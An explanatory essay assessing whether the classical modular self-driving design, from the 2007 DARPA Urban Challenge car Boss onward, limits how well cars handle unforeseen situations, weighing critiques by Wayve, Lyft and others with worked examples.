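# Does the classical self-driving design limit how well cars handle new situations?

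## The driving software of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

A self-driving car runs on software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) recounts that for more than two decades the dominant design for this software was a chain of modules. A module is a program with one job, such as finding the objects around the car or choosing a path between them. The data it passes to the next module is called the interface, and engineers fix in advance what it can contain, for instance a list of boxes with positions, speeds and class labels. The classical stack is a chain of this kind with stages for perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those objects will go next), planning (what the car should do) and control (how to move the wheel and pedals). Engineers write the planning module largely as rules.

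The classical design had its major public success on 3 November 2007, when six robotic cars finished the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Much of the self-driving industry that followed divided the driving problem in the same way. Critics have since argued that this division limits how well a car handles situations its engineers did not foresee.

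### The contest

DARPA began its driving contests after Congress called for a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The first was a 142-mile desert race in 2004, in which the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009, *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*). A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. Neither race had moving obstacles. The Urban Challenge added them. DARPA (2006) announced it as a set of simulated military supply missions in a mock urban area, with safe operation in traffic as its purpose.

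The course ran through the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California, and included a couple of short dirt roads. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final. Their vehicles had to follow California's traffic rules over about 85 km while merging, passing, parking and waiting their turn at junctions. They shared the road with one another and with cars driven by professionals. DARPA put the number of these cars at 30, while the winning team put it at about 50.

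Six vehicles finished, three of them without human intervention. Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe, won in 4 hours and 10 minutes, about 19 minutes faster than Stanford's Junior and 26 minutes faster than Virginia Tech's Odin. Carnegie Mellon University led the Boss team, which included General Motors, Caterpillar, Continental and Intel. The finishers made navigation errors, and two robots collided at low speed, but nobody had seen machines drive like this among other traffic before.

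The teams received a map file of the course two days ahead, but the list of checkpoints, which determined the route, came only five minutes before launch, so they knew the streets in advance but not the order in which the cars would drive them. DARPA also supplied closely spaced waypoints along the roads. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), the main account of Boss, acknowledges that the contest left out much of ordinary driving, including pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic. The result is good evidence that the design could handle a known road network with a limited range of other road users, but weak evidence about anything wider.

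### Sense, plan, act

Boss's software descends from an older robotics scheme called sense-plan-act. As Gat (1998) defines it in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a sensing system turns raw sensor data into a world model, a planner uses the model and a goal to work out a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Information flows in only one direction. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the modelling and planning, and executing the plan is comparatively easy, like running a computer program.

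By 1985 the scheme's weaknesses were clear. Planning takes time, and the world may change before the plan is ready. A step may also turn out differently than the plan assumed, and the remaining steps then run in the wrong circumstances. Gat calls this second problem "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed connecting sensors to motors through layers of simple reactions, with almost no models or plans. Robots built this way avoided collisions quickly, but their designers struggled to extend them to complicated tasks. The compromise that became standard has three layers: a fast controller that reacts to sensor readings, a slow planner for anything that requires looking ahead, and a sequencer between them that selects which behaviour to run.

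Boss belongs to this later family. Its builders described it as a perception layer feeding a world model to "a classical three-tier control architecture". It was not strictly a sense-plan-act machine, because it replanned continually, its motion planner reported failures to the layer above, and the planning software could aim two of the sensor pods. But it kept the older scheme's order of work, first building a model of the world and then planning with it, which is usually what people mean when they call the classical stack "sense-plan-act".

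### One decision, from sensor to steering wheel

About 60 processes made up Boss's software, in the groups below. The right-hand column gives examples of what engineers supplied by hand.

| Module | What it passes on | Supplied by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A grid of static obstacles, a list of moving vehicles with predicted paths, the car's position on the road | The road map, filters for each sensor's false readings, the thresholds for "moving" |
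| Mission planning | The cheapest route to the next checkpoint from every point on the map | The costs of time, distance and difficult manoeuvres |
| Behavioural planning | A goal a short way ahead, with limits on speed and acceleration | Traffic rules, waiting times, safe gaps |
| Motion planning | A trajectory, meaning a path with speeds along it | The terms that score one trajectory against another |
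| Control | Commands to steering, brake and throttle | A model of how the vehicle responds |

For example, Boss might be waiting at a stop line to turn left across a road whose traffic does not have to stop, while another car waits at the opposite stop line.

Boss had 17 sensors, most of them lasers and radars. The main one was a spinning 64-beam laser scanner (a lidar) on the roof, which measured distances all around the car out to 70 metres. The team relied little on cameras because it judged that direct measurements of range and speed would matter more in this contest than camera images, which hold more information but are harder to interpret.

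The perception software reduced these readings to the three-part world model in the table. It stored static obstacles in a regular grid and represented moving objects as rectangles, or as points where the data did not support a shape. Each moving object had a velocity and two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it was moving now and one for whether it had been seen moving recently. An object got the second label after about 0.4 seconds of motion and lost it after roughly 10 seconds at rest. The tracker did not try to recognise which objects were vehicles, but it compared readings with the map and discarded candidate moving objects that were too far from any road. The tracker also handled prediction, which had no separate module, by extending each vehicle's motion along its lane, with several alternatives where the lane branched.

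Boss estimated its position by combining satellite and inertial measurements with laser detection of painted lane markings, then matching the result to a road map that the team had traced by hand from aerial images. In one test, the engineers covered the satellite antennas with aluminium, and the car still kept its lane for more than 5.7 km. Later developers made such maps far more detailed. The classical stack's HD map, prepared in advance, contains lanes, signs and road geometry. Using it while driving removes much of the work that the perception software would otherwise have to do.

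Mission planning had by this point supplied the reason for turning left. It treated the road network as a graph of waypoints, gave each link a cost and computed the cheapest route from every waypoint to the next checkpoint, so that a missed turn never left the car without a route. When the car met a blocked road, the software added a penalty to that link, which shrank with time:

c = p × 2^(−a/h)

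Here p is the starting penalty, a is the time since the car last observed the blockage, and h is the time the penalty takes to halve. After long enough, the penalty was so small that the car might try the blocked road again.

The behavioural planner came next, and it is the part that most resembles a driver's knowledge of the highway code. *Tartan Racing* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2007), a design paper from before the race, describes it as a set of state machines, programs that are always in one of a few named states and move to another when a written condition holds. Its behaviours included "Drive Down Road" and "Handle Intersection". At the stop line, "Handle Intersection" applied, and it had to resolve two questions.

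The software decided whose turn it was among the cars at stop lines by which had arrived first. It drew a small polygon around each stop line, reaching 3 metres back along the lane, and recorded when a car's front bumper entered it. To reproduce the custom of giving way to the right, it treated a car on the right as having arrived slightly earlier than it had, and a car on the left as having arrived slightly later. An adjustment of half a second worked well.

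The other was whether the gap in the moving traffic was long enough. For a lane that Boss had to cross, the time it needed was

T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

that is, the time to complete the manoeuvre from a standstill, plus the longest delay in the system, plus a safe spacing between vehicles. For the lane Boss was joining, the time to reach the speed of traffic replaced the first term if it was longer. For each approaching car the software then divided the distance to the point of possible collision by the car's speed, taken a little high to allow for measurement error. Suppose the turn takes 5 seconds, the delay is half a second and the spacing 1 second. The gap must then exceed 6.5 seconds. A car 80 metres off at 13 metres per second will arrive in about 6.2, so Boss stays put. Every lane had to remain clear for a full second before the software released the car, because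 tracked vehicles sometimes flickered out of the list.

These rules were sensible, but they relied on other cars not going much faster than a lane's maximum speed. The software searched each lane only as far back as a car could travel at that speed in the required time, plus a safety margin, so a much faster car could start beyond that stretch and still arrive too soon. The rules also did not cover some kinds of junction. The team classed a crossing with four yield signs as "ill formed" and did not guarantee that Boss would handle it correctly.

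Once the way was clear, the behavioural planner issued a goal on the far side of the junction. The motion planner generated smooth and sharper trajectories ending at slightly different sideways offsets from the middle of the lane. It scored each for closeness to obstacles, distance from the centreline, smoothness and a few other factors, and sent the best one to the controller. The controller worked the steering and brake through electric motors and sent commands to the engine electronically.

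A planner like this is called a rule-based planner because its choices come from rules or cost terms that engineers write and tune. In a learned planner, the choices come from a model trained on driving data or in simulation. Boss's engineers tuned its planner by trial, using 12 metres for a lane change and half a second at a junction because those values had worked.

MIT's Talos, which came fourth, had the same division into sensing, modelling, planning and control as Boss. It ran on about 140,000 lines of code. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (Leonard, How and colleagues) describes a chain of lane tracker, obstacle detectors, navigator, motion planner and controller, comparable to Boss's. Talos relied less on the map and more on its sensors than Boss did, and it used a single motion planner for roads and car parks, where Boss had two.

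### What happened when the rules ran out

Boss's builders knew that no list of rules covers everything, so they added a recovery system that did not need to identify what had gone wrong and tried riskier manoeuvres after each failure. If the car could not get down its lane, the software tried a goal 20 metres ahead, then others up to about 40 metres ahead, then one 10 metres behind, in case a different viewpoint helped. After that, it might order a U-turn or, on a one-way road, drop the requirement to stay near the lane. If the car had not moved a metre in five minutes, a separate program picked a random spot nearby and sent it there.

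In the final, this system intervened 17 times, and the mildest measure was enough in 14 of those cases. The team called the system a key element of its win. It shows that hand-written software can help in a new situation, though only to a limited extent. Trying one goal after another suits a closed course, where a stationary car mostly just loses time. On a public road, a car that reverses, waits and tries again may itself be a hazard.

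### What Boss's builders found missing

Urmson and colleagues, who had the least reason to find fault with the design, drew lessons from the race that anticipate much of the later criticism.

Boss's team wrote that "human-level urban driving will require a rich representation". Boss's planners worked with lanes, two grids and a list of rectangles, and the software counted an object as a vehicle if it had recently moved and was in a lane or car park. The planner received no other information about the object, so Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Better lasers would not have fixed this, because the interface had no place for the extra information. The team proposed adding more semantic information to the interface within the same general design, which might have fixed it.

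The team behind Boss also knew of no formal method for verifying software that senses the world and acts in it, though engineers can prove a planning algorithm correct on its own terms. The team relied on testing instead. Boss drove more than 3,000 km by itself during development, and a playbook listed over 250 driving events, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction. The team warned that such a list makes it too easy to "teach to the test" and produce a car that passes every listed scenario but is not robust in a varied world. They added sessions in which human drivers engaged Boss in unscripted ways, but conceded that this guaranteed nothing. A learned driver would have had the same problem, since it can also do well on the scenarios its developers thought to collect and badly on others.

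The worry about test lists comes from what the industry now calls the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Nebot and Berrio Perez list it as the first limitation of rule-based driving software, because nobody can write a rule for every situation when the number of possible situations is effectively unbounded.

Driving is also social. Drivers ease off slightly, wave or make eye contact to signal that they will let someone in, most often when the normal rules have to bend for traffic to flow. Boss could not read these signals, but its builders had noticed how quickly human drivers adapted to the robots. They thought it might be easier for people to learn the conventions of robotic driving than for robots to learn those of human driving.

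Boss's team suggested letting the car ask a remote human for help. Much of the software's complexity came from having to recover from every failure without help, and recovery was slow. With remote help, the software could be simpler. The team estimated that Boss might have asked three times in its four hours on the course and saved about 15 minutes. If the car asked too often, however, the benefit of autonomy would disappear.

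By 2009, Urmson and colleagues had gone further, writing that artificial intelligence and machine learning would best address many of the remaining problems, because these required complicated models that are "difficult to explicitly encode". They came close to conceding the critics' premise about hand-written rules, but left open whether learning should go inside the modules or replace them.

### Learned driving before and after the contest

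By 2007, learned driving was almost twenty years old. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon built ALVINN, a small neural network that computed a steering command from a coarse camera image and range readings. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples, in this case recordings of human steering. Because careful drivers seldom drift off centre, Pomerleau had to add images altered to show the view from a car that had drifted, paired with the steering that would bring it back. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces its learned steering system back to ALVINN.

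DARPA paid for a successor, the 2003 DAVE project, which put a larger network on a model car 50 cm long with two cameras. The car could drive through a building site littered with debris, but only for tens of metres at a time before crashing. It also tended to steer towards the sun when the sun was low. This was far short of the 85 km of street traffic in the 2007 challenge, so the teams had good reason to write their planners by hand.

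ALVINN and DAVE are early examples of end-to-end training, in which developers train a system as one differentiable whole. The system may still have identifiable parts, but an error in the driving leads to adjustments in all of them, including the stage that first processes the images.

The people who built the classical design took it into industry. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that eight of the roughly 15 members of Google's car project, which later became Waymo, had ties to Carnegie Mellon. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford headed the project, and the team included Chris Urmson, who had led Boss's technical development. In the following years, graphics processors made it practical to train large neural networks, and networks specialised for images went from a "shunned technology" to the mainstream, as Bojarski and colleagues put it.

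Neural networks entered the classical stack through perception, because people can label the cars and pedestrians in an image and a network can learn from the labels. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, a paper from the London driving-software company Wayve, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) judged that this approach had largely succeeded. Prediction came next. Boss had predicted traffic by moving rectangles, which represented vehicles, along lanes. From 2018, developers including Waymo, Lyft and Argo released large datasets and published many papers on forecasting what other road users will do. The behavioural planner changed least. In 2021 the Wayve researchers still described it as a highly engineered "expert system", meaning software that applies rules written by specialists.

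## The claim that the classical design cannot scale

Hawke and colleagues at Wayve argued that adding more learning to the classical stack one module at a time would not produce cars that could drive in many places. They called the classical design AV1.0 and proposed replacing it with AV2.0, in which a trained network would do most of the work between the sensors and the planned path. Their short position paper offers reasoning but no experiments.

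### The Wayve argument, step by step

1. Self-driving has not spread easily, so something is missing.
2. The candidate causes are technical scalability, the engineering effort that safety demands, unit economics (whether each car can earn more than it costs) and regulation.
3. Safety engineering, unit economics and regulation are not the main cause.
4. Technical scalability therefore is.
5. Within the software, the weak points are behaviour prediction and planning.
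6. These are weak because they depend on hand-made descriptions of the world and on planners that work as expert systems.
7. Developers therefore need to rethink the division into modules, because improving each module will probably not be enough.

Technical scalability here means the ability of decision-making software to generalise to new situations quickly, and well enough for deployment. Because the definition includes speed, a car that could learn any city, but only after three years of engineering, would not meet it. Hawke and colleagues give no figure for "quickly" and do not say whether deployment includes cars with a person supervising.

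They then go through the classical stack one module at a time:

| Module | Problem it has to solve | Limit, according to Hawke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Observing enough to make the right decision | Little: away from motorways, the raw data already contain enough |
| Localisation and mapping | Finding the car's place on a known map | Maps need upkeep as the world changes, and a robust decision-maker might not need them |
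| Perception | Extracting what matters from the raw data | The algorithms are very good, but engineers choose the categories, and a person walking a bicycle may not fit them |
| Behaviour prediction | Estimating what others will do | Errors in perception carry over, and the answer depends on the car's own plan |
| Behaviour planning | Deciding how to pursue the goal | It is very hard to tell whether the planner's input is enough for every decision, and expert systems are brittle |
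| Motion planning | Finding a path over the next short stretch | Works well, but cannot make up for bad decisions or constraints from earlier stages |
| Control | Following the path | Well understood, except on slippery roads |

The entry on prediction is the most convincing. Suppose a self-driving car needs to merge into a slow queue. Whether the driver alongside leaves a gap depends partly on whether the car starts to edge over. A prediction module that runs before the car's move is planned has to forecast that driver's behaviour as though the move made no difference. Better forecasting within the module cannot remove this error, so it is a good reason to question the boundary between prediction and planning. It is a much weaker reason to remove the other boundaries, since engineers could combine those two modules and leave the rest of the stack alone.

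In the entry on perception, Hawke and colleagues object to the interface. They think perception can already detect almost anything a developer asks for, but they worry that someone has to decide in advance what to ask for. Boss's builders had run into the same problem with a planner that could not tell a barrel from a stopped car.

The Wayve team cited GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero and AlphaStar, which learned to play games, as support for training a system as a whole. They argued that hand-built layers had not been able to model those tasks well enough, and that driving is similarly complex. The comparison is suggestive, but a game-playing program can practise millions of times in an exact copy of its task, which is not possible for a car.

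AV2.0 also departs less from the classical design than its name implies. Hawke and colleagues would keep classical control methods for following a path and allow separate, interpretable safety systems for specific failures. They also list generalisation to new situations among seven problems that learned driving still had to solve. They write that a learned system would move to a new area with relative ease "if the representation generalizes" and that "no classical AV stack can do this", so they were comparing what classical systems had done with what a learned system might do.

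### Elimination, and a clue from research papers

An argument by elimination works only if the list of causes is complete and each cause is ruled out for good reasons. Hawke and colleagues rule out three causes in one paragraph. They argue that time and investment can solve safety engineering. They also argue that regulators around the world have shown willingness, so approval will come once the technology performs. Finally, they argue that costs per car fall with volume and that investors have plenty of capital.

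These reasons are weak. The paper rules out safety engineering as the obstacle to scale because time and money would solve it, but doesn't apply the same test to technical scalability, which time and money might also solve. It rules out unit economics because costs would come down "if sufficient utilisation and scale was technically possible". That assumes technology is what prevents scale, which is what the process of elimination is meant to establish.

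The causes are also hard to tell apart from outside. If software drove well in a new city on its first day but its developer needed a year to show that it was safe there, outsiders would see the same delay as if the software generalised badly. The Wayve team acknowledged that the industry is "tight-lipped" and that their assessment drew on their own experience, publicity, published research and conversations. The driverless fleets that have grown since then provide better evidence on the rival causes than anyone outside the leading companies had in 2021.

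The argument for singling out prediction and planning within the stack relies on different evidence, the datasets and papers on motion prediction that developers had released since 2018. It holds that the industry was working so hard on prediction because prediction was holding it back. That is possible, but companies publish what they are willing to share, and academics work on problems that have public data, so a large dataset can lead to many papers by itself. A burst of research may equally mean that a problem has become tractable. Even if prediction was the bottleneck, the papers cannot show whether the solution is a better prediction module or no separate module.

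The paper's wording is often cautious. It says that the classical design "arguably" limits generalisation, that symbolic data "may not generalize well", and that solving prediction and planning within the present boundaries is "unlikely to be sufficient alone". People who cite the paper for the claim that modular driving cannot scale are making a stronger claim than the paper does in most places.

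All four authors worked for Wayve, which sells the alternative to the classical design. Alex Kendall, one of the four and now the company's chief executive, recalled in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve opened its pitch to its first investors in 2017 with the case against the hand-engineered stack. Wayve therefore held this conclusion at least four years before the paper. The company has since raised $2.8 billion and is courting carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). The argument may still be right, but several of its steps are expert judgements without data, and those deserve less weight from people with such a large financial stake in the conclusion. Wayve's own technology has not yet settled the question, since the London rides it launched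 with Uber are supervised (Wayve, 2026).

### Re-tuning, road tests and tangled code

At almost the same time, *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain et al., 2021), from Lyft's self-driving division, Level 5, made a related argument with more emphasis on money. It blamed the industry's slow progress on too much hand-engineering, too much reliance on road testing and the high cost of running fleets.

A rule-based planner's tuned numbers, such as Boss's half-second adjustment at junctions, may suit one city but not another, and the Lyft group estimated that re-tuning takes person-years of work for each new location. The group judged existing simulators too weak to reduce this work, so developers had to test changes with real cars and paid staff. This slows progress on rare events, which a small fleet seldom encounters.

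The group knew these costs first-hand, but only from one programme, Level 5, which Lyft had already agreed to sell when the paper appeared. Woven Planet (2021), a Toyota subsidiary, completed the purchase four days later.

The need for re-tuning is a fair criticism of rule-based planners, but weak simulators and expensive road tests are problems for every design. A learned driver needs a trustworthy simulator at least as much as a rule-based one does, and a better simulator would also speed up rule tuning.

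A different paper with the same main title, *Autonomy 2.0* by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), focused on the software itself. It argued that a classical stack improves in proportion to the number of engineers working on it, when it should improve with data and computing power. When a test car fails, engineers have to find and change the module or rule responsible, and the change often causes trouble elsewhere because each module has adapted to the faults of the one before it. For example, a planner's thresholds may suit a perception module that reports pedestrians late. If engineers improve the perception module so that it reports pedestrians early, the planner may start braking for people who were never going to cross.

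Wu and colleagues examined more than 400 issues associated with the planning modules of Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Of these, 47% concerned a situation that Apollo failed to handle, and 30% were software engineering problems, such as interfaces with other modules. This is the most direct evidence in the three papers. It fits the complaint that rules cannot cover every situation, and it suggests that integrating the modules is also a substantial burden. But the study did not compare Apollo with a learned planner. A learned planner would also fail to handle some situations, and the count does not show whether there would be fewer of them.

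The paper's other numbers are weaker evidence. Apollo's perception code is ten times the size of BEVFormer, a research model with excellent perception results, but BEVFormer uses only cameras, while Apollo also processes lidar data and detects traffic lights. The paper also compares Microsoft and Alphabet, which spend under 20% of their operating expenditure on research and development, with the self-driving truck company TuSimple and its competitor Aurora, which spend over 70%. Any company without a mature product would spend a large share on research and development, whatever its software design.

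The paper also presents California's test records from 2018 to 2022 as evidence of stagnation. The number of vehicles rose from 400 to 1,500 and annual mileage from 2 million to 5 million, while disengagements stayed above 2,000 a year. A disengagement is when the software stops driving or a test driver takes over. If the yearly count was close to 2,000 throughout, the average distance between disengagements rose from about 1,000 miles to 2,500, which is an improvement, though a slow one for an industry spending billions.

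Wu and colleagues would keep two modules, one for perception and one for action, each a single large network, with "well-defined software interfaces". A later version of *Autonomy 2.0* in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* predicts that the difference between the two tasks will probably persist even in a fully end-to-end system. Perception has one right answer because the past happened in only one way, whereas a planner chooses among many acceptable futures. This is a case against complicated hand-written software, but it leaves the division of driving into functions largely intact.

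### Four things that "modular" can mean

The three papers criticize the same design, but not always the same part of it. A stack can be called modular because it divides driving into separate functions, because people define the interfaces between them, because it has a rule-based planner or, more loosely, because it depends on an HD map. A developer can drop one of these features and keep the others, so each objection needs its own evidence.

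| Target | Who attacks it, and how | Evidence for the objection | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division into functions | Hawke and colleagues: prediction and planning depend on each other, so the boundaries need a rethink | A network without separate functions copes better with new situations than a divided one trained jointly on the same data | The divided system does as well or better |
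| Hand-defined interfaces | Hawke and colleagues: the chosen categories omit what a decision needs. Wu and colleagues: interfaces take constant work | Crashes in which the sensors captured the crucial fact and the interface had no place for it | A planner that receives only accurate boxes and labels does as well in rare situations as one that receives richer data |
| Rule-based planners | All three papers: rules are brittle, need re-tuning and pile up | Replacing only the planner with a learned one improves driving in unfamiliar situations | Rules match learned planners in closed-loop tests, or move to new cities with little re-tuning |
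| HD maps | Hawke and colleagues: maps need upkeep and may be unnecessary | Cars fail where the map is out of date, or mapping delays each launch | Mapping a city is quick and cheap, and cars cope when the road has changed |

Hawke and colleagues draw a conclusion about the division into functions, but most of their evidence is about the planner and the interfaces. A reader can accept that hand-written planners are brittle and still see no reason to merge perception with planning.

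Several developers have taken this position. Chris Urmson, who worked on Boss and went on to run Aurora, agrees with much of the criticism of rules. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) writes that a purely logic-based approach is "bound to fail" because no simple set of statements can tell a driver whether to take a tight gap. But he expects a purely end-to-end system to fail too. People roll through stop signs, so he expects a network trained on their driving to do the same, and engineers to patch its output case by case until nobody can maintain the code. Aurora therefore writes down the firm rules, such as stopping at red lights, and lets the system learn everything else.

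His colleague Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, defends dividing the system into meaningful parts because engineers can then check each part separately. To test whether a car reads traffic lights correctly, they do not need to try every combination of light and surrounding traffic. He adds that the internal predictions can be explicit, such as "the light is red", or learned numbers that capture the same fact. A system that used learned numbers would have functional parts without a hand-written message between them. The truck developer Torc describes another combination. Its *AV 3.0* has modules for perception, prediction and planning, which the company trains end-to-end and surrounds with rule-based guardrails.

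General Motors has accepted the critics' main charge but kept part of the classical structure. Agarwal (2026) writes in *Compound AI* that modular systems generalise less well to new areas and rare situations. GM's planner therefore receives learned features directly from the sensors, but it also receives readable lists of tracked objects and map elements. These companies also have products to sell, and their descriptions don't prove that the combined designs drive better, but they do show that in practice a system can have some of the four features without the others.

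Kendall has since narrowed his criticism. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he called the basic distinction between AV1.0 and AV2.0 "maybe unfair" today, since every serious developer uses deep learning somewhere in the stack. He still faults established systems for hand-made interfaces, reliance on HD maps and perhaps too much hardware, but that list omits the 2021 complaint about expert-system planners.

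### A ceiling or a high cost

"Cannot scale" may mean that a design will never get past a certain level, however hard its developers work, or that it will get there slowly and at great expense. A simple formula separates the two:

f = c + a × E^(−b)

Here f is the rate of failures in unfamiliar situations and E is the effort spent, in engineering hours, data or money. a sets how much of the failure rate effort can remove, b sets how quickly effort removes it, and c is the rate that remains regardless of effort. A design has a ceiling if c is higher than the public will tolerate. If c is close to zero but b is small, the design has no such ceiling but takes a lot of effort to improve. Cutting failures tenfold then takes 100 times the effort when b is 0.5, and ten billion times when b is 0.1.

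Progress that is levelling off and progress that is just very slow produce similar curves over a few years, so a handful of annual figures from California are not enough to distinguish them.

Needing too many resources can stop a design from scaling as surely as a hard limit on performance can, and this objection applies to learned driving as well. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes the objection on behalf of Mobileye, which develops driving systems and promotes its own tool for finding rare failures. The paper says that the exponent for large learned models, which describes how fast error falls as data and parameters grow, is typically less than 0.1. At 0.1, reducing a model's error from one in a hundred to one in a million would take about 10^40 times more data and parameters, which the paper calls "a wall". The arithmetic is right, but it extends a trend across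 forty orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured the trend over anything like that range. Kendall accepts the general point. He said that with unlimited data, Wayve's present approach would produce a car that drives anywhere, but that this is neither economically nor technically feasible, so what matters is how much a system learns from each example.

Critics of the classical stack use both meanings. Jain and colleagues describe a cost, since a developer can pay for re-tuning in every city if the business supports it. The Wayve definition is also partly about cost because it includes the word "quickly", but "no classical AV stack can do this" is a claim about a ceiling. The objection to interfaces falls in between. A planner can never use a fact that its input leaves out, which is a ceiling for that interface, but engineers can add the missing field, as Boss's team proposed. The cost then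 depends on how many fields they have to add.

The tangled code that Wu and colleagues describe could limit how far a classical stack can improve, as well as slow the work. Suppose each repair causes r new faults on average. Clearing one fault and those that follow from it then takes 1 + r + r² + … repairs, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the team makes two repairs for every original fault, and if r is 0.9 it makes ten. Once r reaches 1, the work never ends. Wu and colleagues describe the mechanism but do not measure r, so we can't tell from their paper how close any real stack is to that point.

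A broader version of the ceiling claim comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, which Wu and colleagues cite. Sutton observed that building human knowledge into an AI system always helps in the short term, but that progress eventually "plateaus" and methods based on more computation overtake this approach. This pattern from the history of AI does not show how good a driving system can get before it plateaus. If that level is higher than a safe taxi service needs, a company can do well with the classical design for years.

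Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, described a different ceiling, which comes from the roads and from how developers fix their systems. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and a developer that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once in 100 million miles, the developer sees every kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles, testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that with so many rare surprises, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make the car safe enough.

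This calculation assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, and it applies whether or not the car has modules. If the 100,000 kinds fell into 100 families of 1,000, and one repair fixed a whole family, the hopeless case would become the easy one, with each family turning up once in 100 million miles. Advocates of learned driving are in effect betting that training on one example will fix many others in the same family, while a new rule will usually fix only the case its author had in mind.

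## Theoretical arguments about fixed interfaces and learned drivers

The case against the classical stack and the case against replacing it with a learned driver are both partly mathematical. The mathematics is fairly simple, and most of the disagreement is about whether its assumptions hold for cars.

### The cost of a narrow interface

If two scenes produce the same interface message but call for different actions, the planner has to treat them alike because it receives only the message. It will therefore be wrong in one of them, however good its rules or training.

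Boss is a real example. Urmson and colleagues explained that its tracker labelled objects only by their current and recent movement. The tracker's labels therefore distinguished a stopped car from a barrel only if Boss had seen the car stop, and then only for about 10 seconds.

Let p be the fraction of stationary objects in Boss's lane that are queued cars, and let the rest be barrels. Boss should wait behind a car and drive round a barrel. Let W be the cost of waiting behind a barrel, let D be the cost of pulling out round a queued car, and let the right action cost nothing. A planner that always waits has an expected loss of (1 − p)W per object, and one that always drives round has an expected loss of pD. Choosing between them at random gives something in between, so the lowest loss that any planner can reach is

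L_min = min[(1 − p)W, pD]

A planner that knew the type of object could reduce the loss to zero, so L_min is the loss caused by the interface. In a system with many messages, the same calculation gives a minimum loss for each one, and the overall minimum is their average, weighted by how often each message occurs.

Suppose a self-driving car loses 60 seconds if it waits behind a barrel. Suppose also that pulling out around a queued car is as bad as losing 300 seconds, because it might meet oncoming traffic.

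| Share of the objects that are cars | Loss if Boss always waits | Loss if Boss always drives round | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (an ordinary street) | 6 seconds | 270 seconds | 6 seconds |
| One in six (a street with some roadworks) | 50 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10% (a long construction site) | 54 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

The figures are invented, but they show why the argument matters for new situations. An interface that does almost no harm on the streets where engineers developed it can do eight times as much harm elsewhere, even though no module has changed.

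Boss's team proposed adding more information about each object. How much this helps depends on the information's accuracy. Suppose each object is labelled "car" or "barrel", and the labels are correct for 95% of cars and 95% of barrels. They don't help on the ordinary street, where cars outnumber barrels nine to one. About a third of the objects labelled "barrel" there are really cars, so waiting is still the better choice. The labels start to help at an accuracy of about 97.8%, and at 99% they cut the loss from 6 seconds to about 2.8.

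The calculation also treats the decision as a single moment, whereas Boss waited partly to gather evidence about what was in front of it. Queued cars usually move eventually, so the longer the object stays still, the more likely it is to be a barrel. Once Boss has waited so long that only one queued car in 45 would still be stationary, the chance that the object is a car has fallen from 90% to one in six, and driving round it is as good as waiting another minute. The loss is therefore unavoidable only if the two scenes produce the same messages for the whole time the car has to decide, which may be short at high speed.

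Boss's grid of static obstacles merged scenes in a similar way. During a qualifying test, the car backed off a kerb, raised a cloud of dust and was stuck for about a minute because the grid recorded the dust as an obstacle. The engineers removed a rule that stopped the software from clearing obstacles in the sensors' blind spot, and did not need to add a category for dust.

The information argument assumes that the sensors can tell the two scenes apart, since otherwise no design could, and that the message format is fixed. It does not apply to a modular system whose interface carries the missing fact, either because an engineer added a field or because the planner also receives learned features, as General Motors' planner does. End-to-end training does not guarantee that a network will keep the fact either. The network also compresses its input, and training favours the distinctions that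 mattered in the training data. If barrels never mattered there, the network may also merge them with cars. Hawke and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for learned drivers. In their example, cargo bikes, road bikes and electric bikes all use cycle lanes but differ greatly in appearance and speed, and a driver has to allow for both the shared lanes and the differences.

### Brooks and the rotten bananas

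The objection to fixed descriptions is older than the self-driving industry. Rodney Brooks, whose layered robots were an early alternative to sense-plan-act, made it in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued against the idea that intelligence works on symbols that stand for things in the world, and that a perception system can supply those symbols without regard to their use. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas. A description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what is enough to plan the climb, but not to decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks concluded that the right description depends on the task.

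He wanted robots to sense the world often instead of relying on stored descriptions, because "the world is its own best model". His laboratory's robot Herbert collected empty drinks cans from office desks, and the modules that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. The arm began to move when wheel sensors showed that the body had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can.

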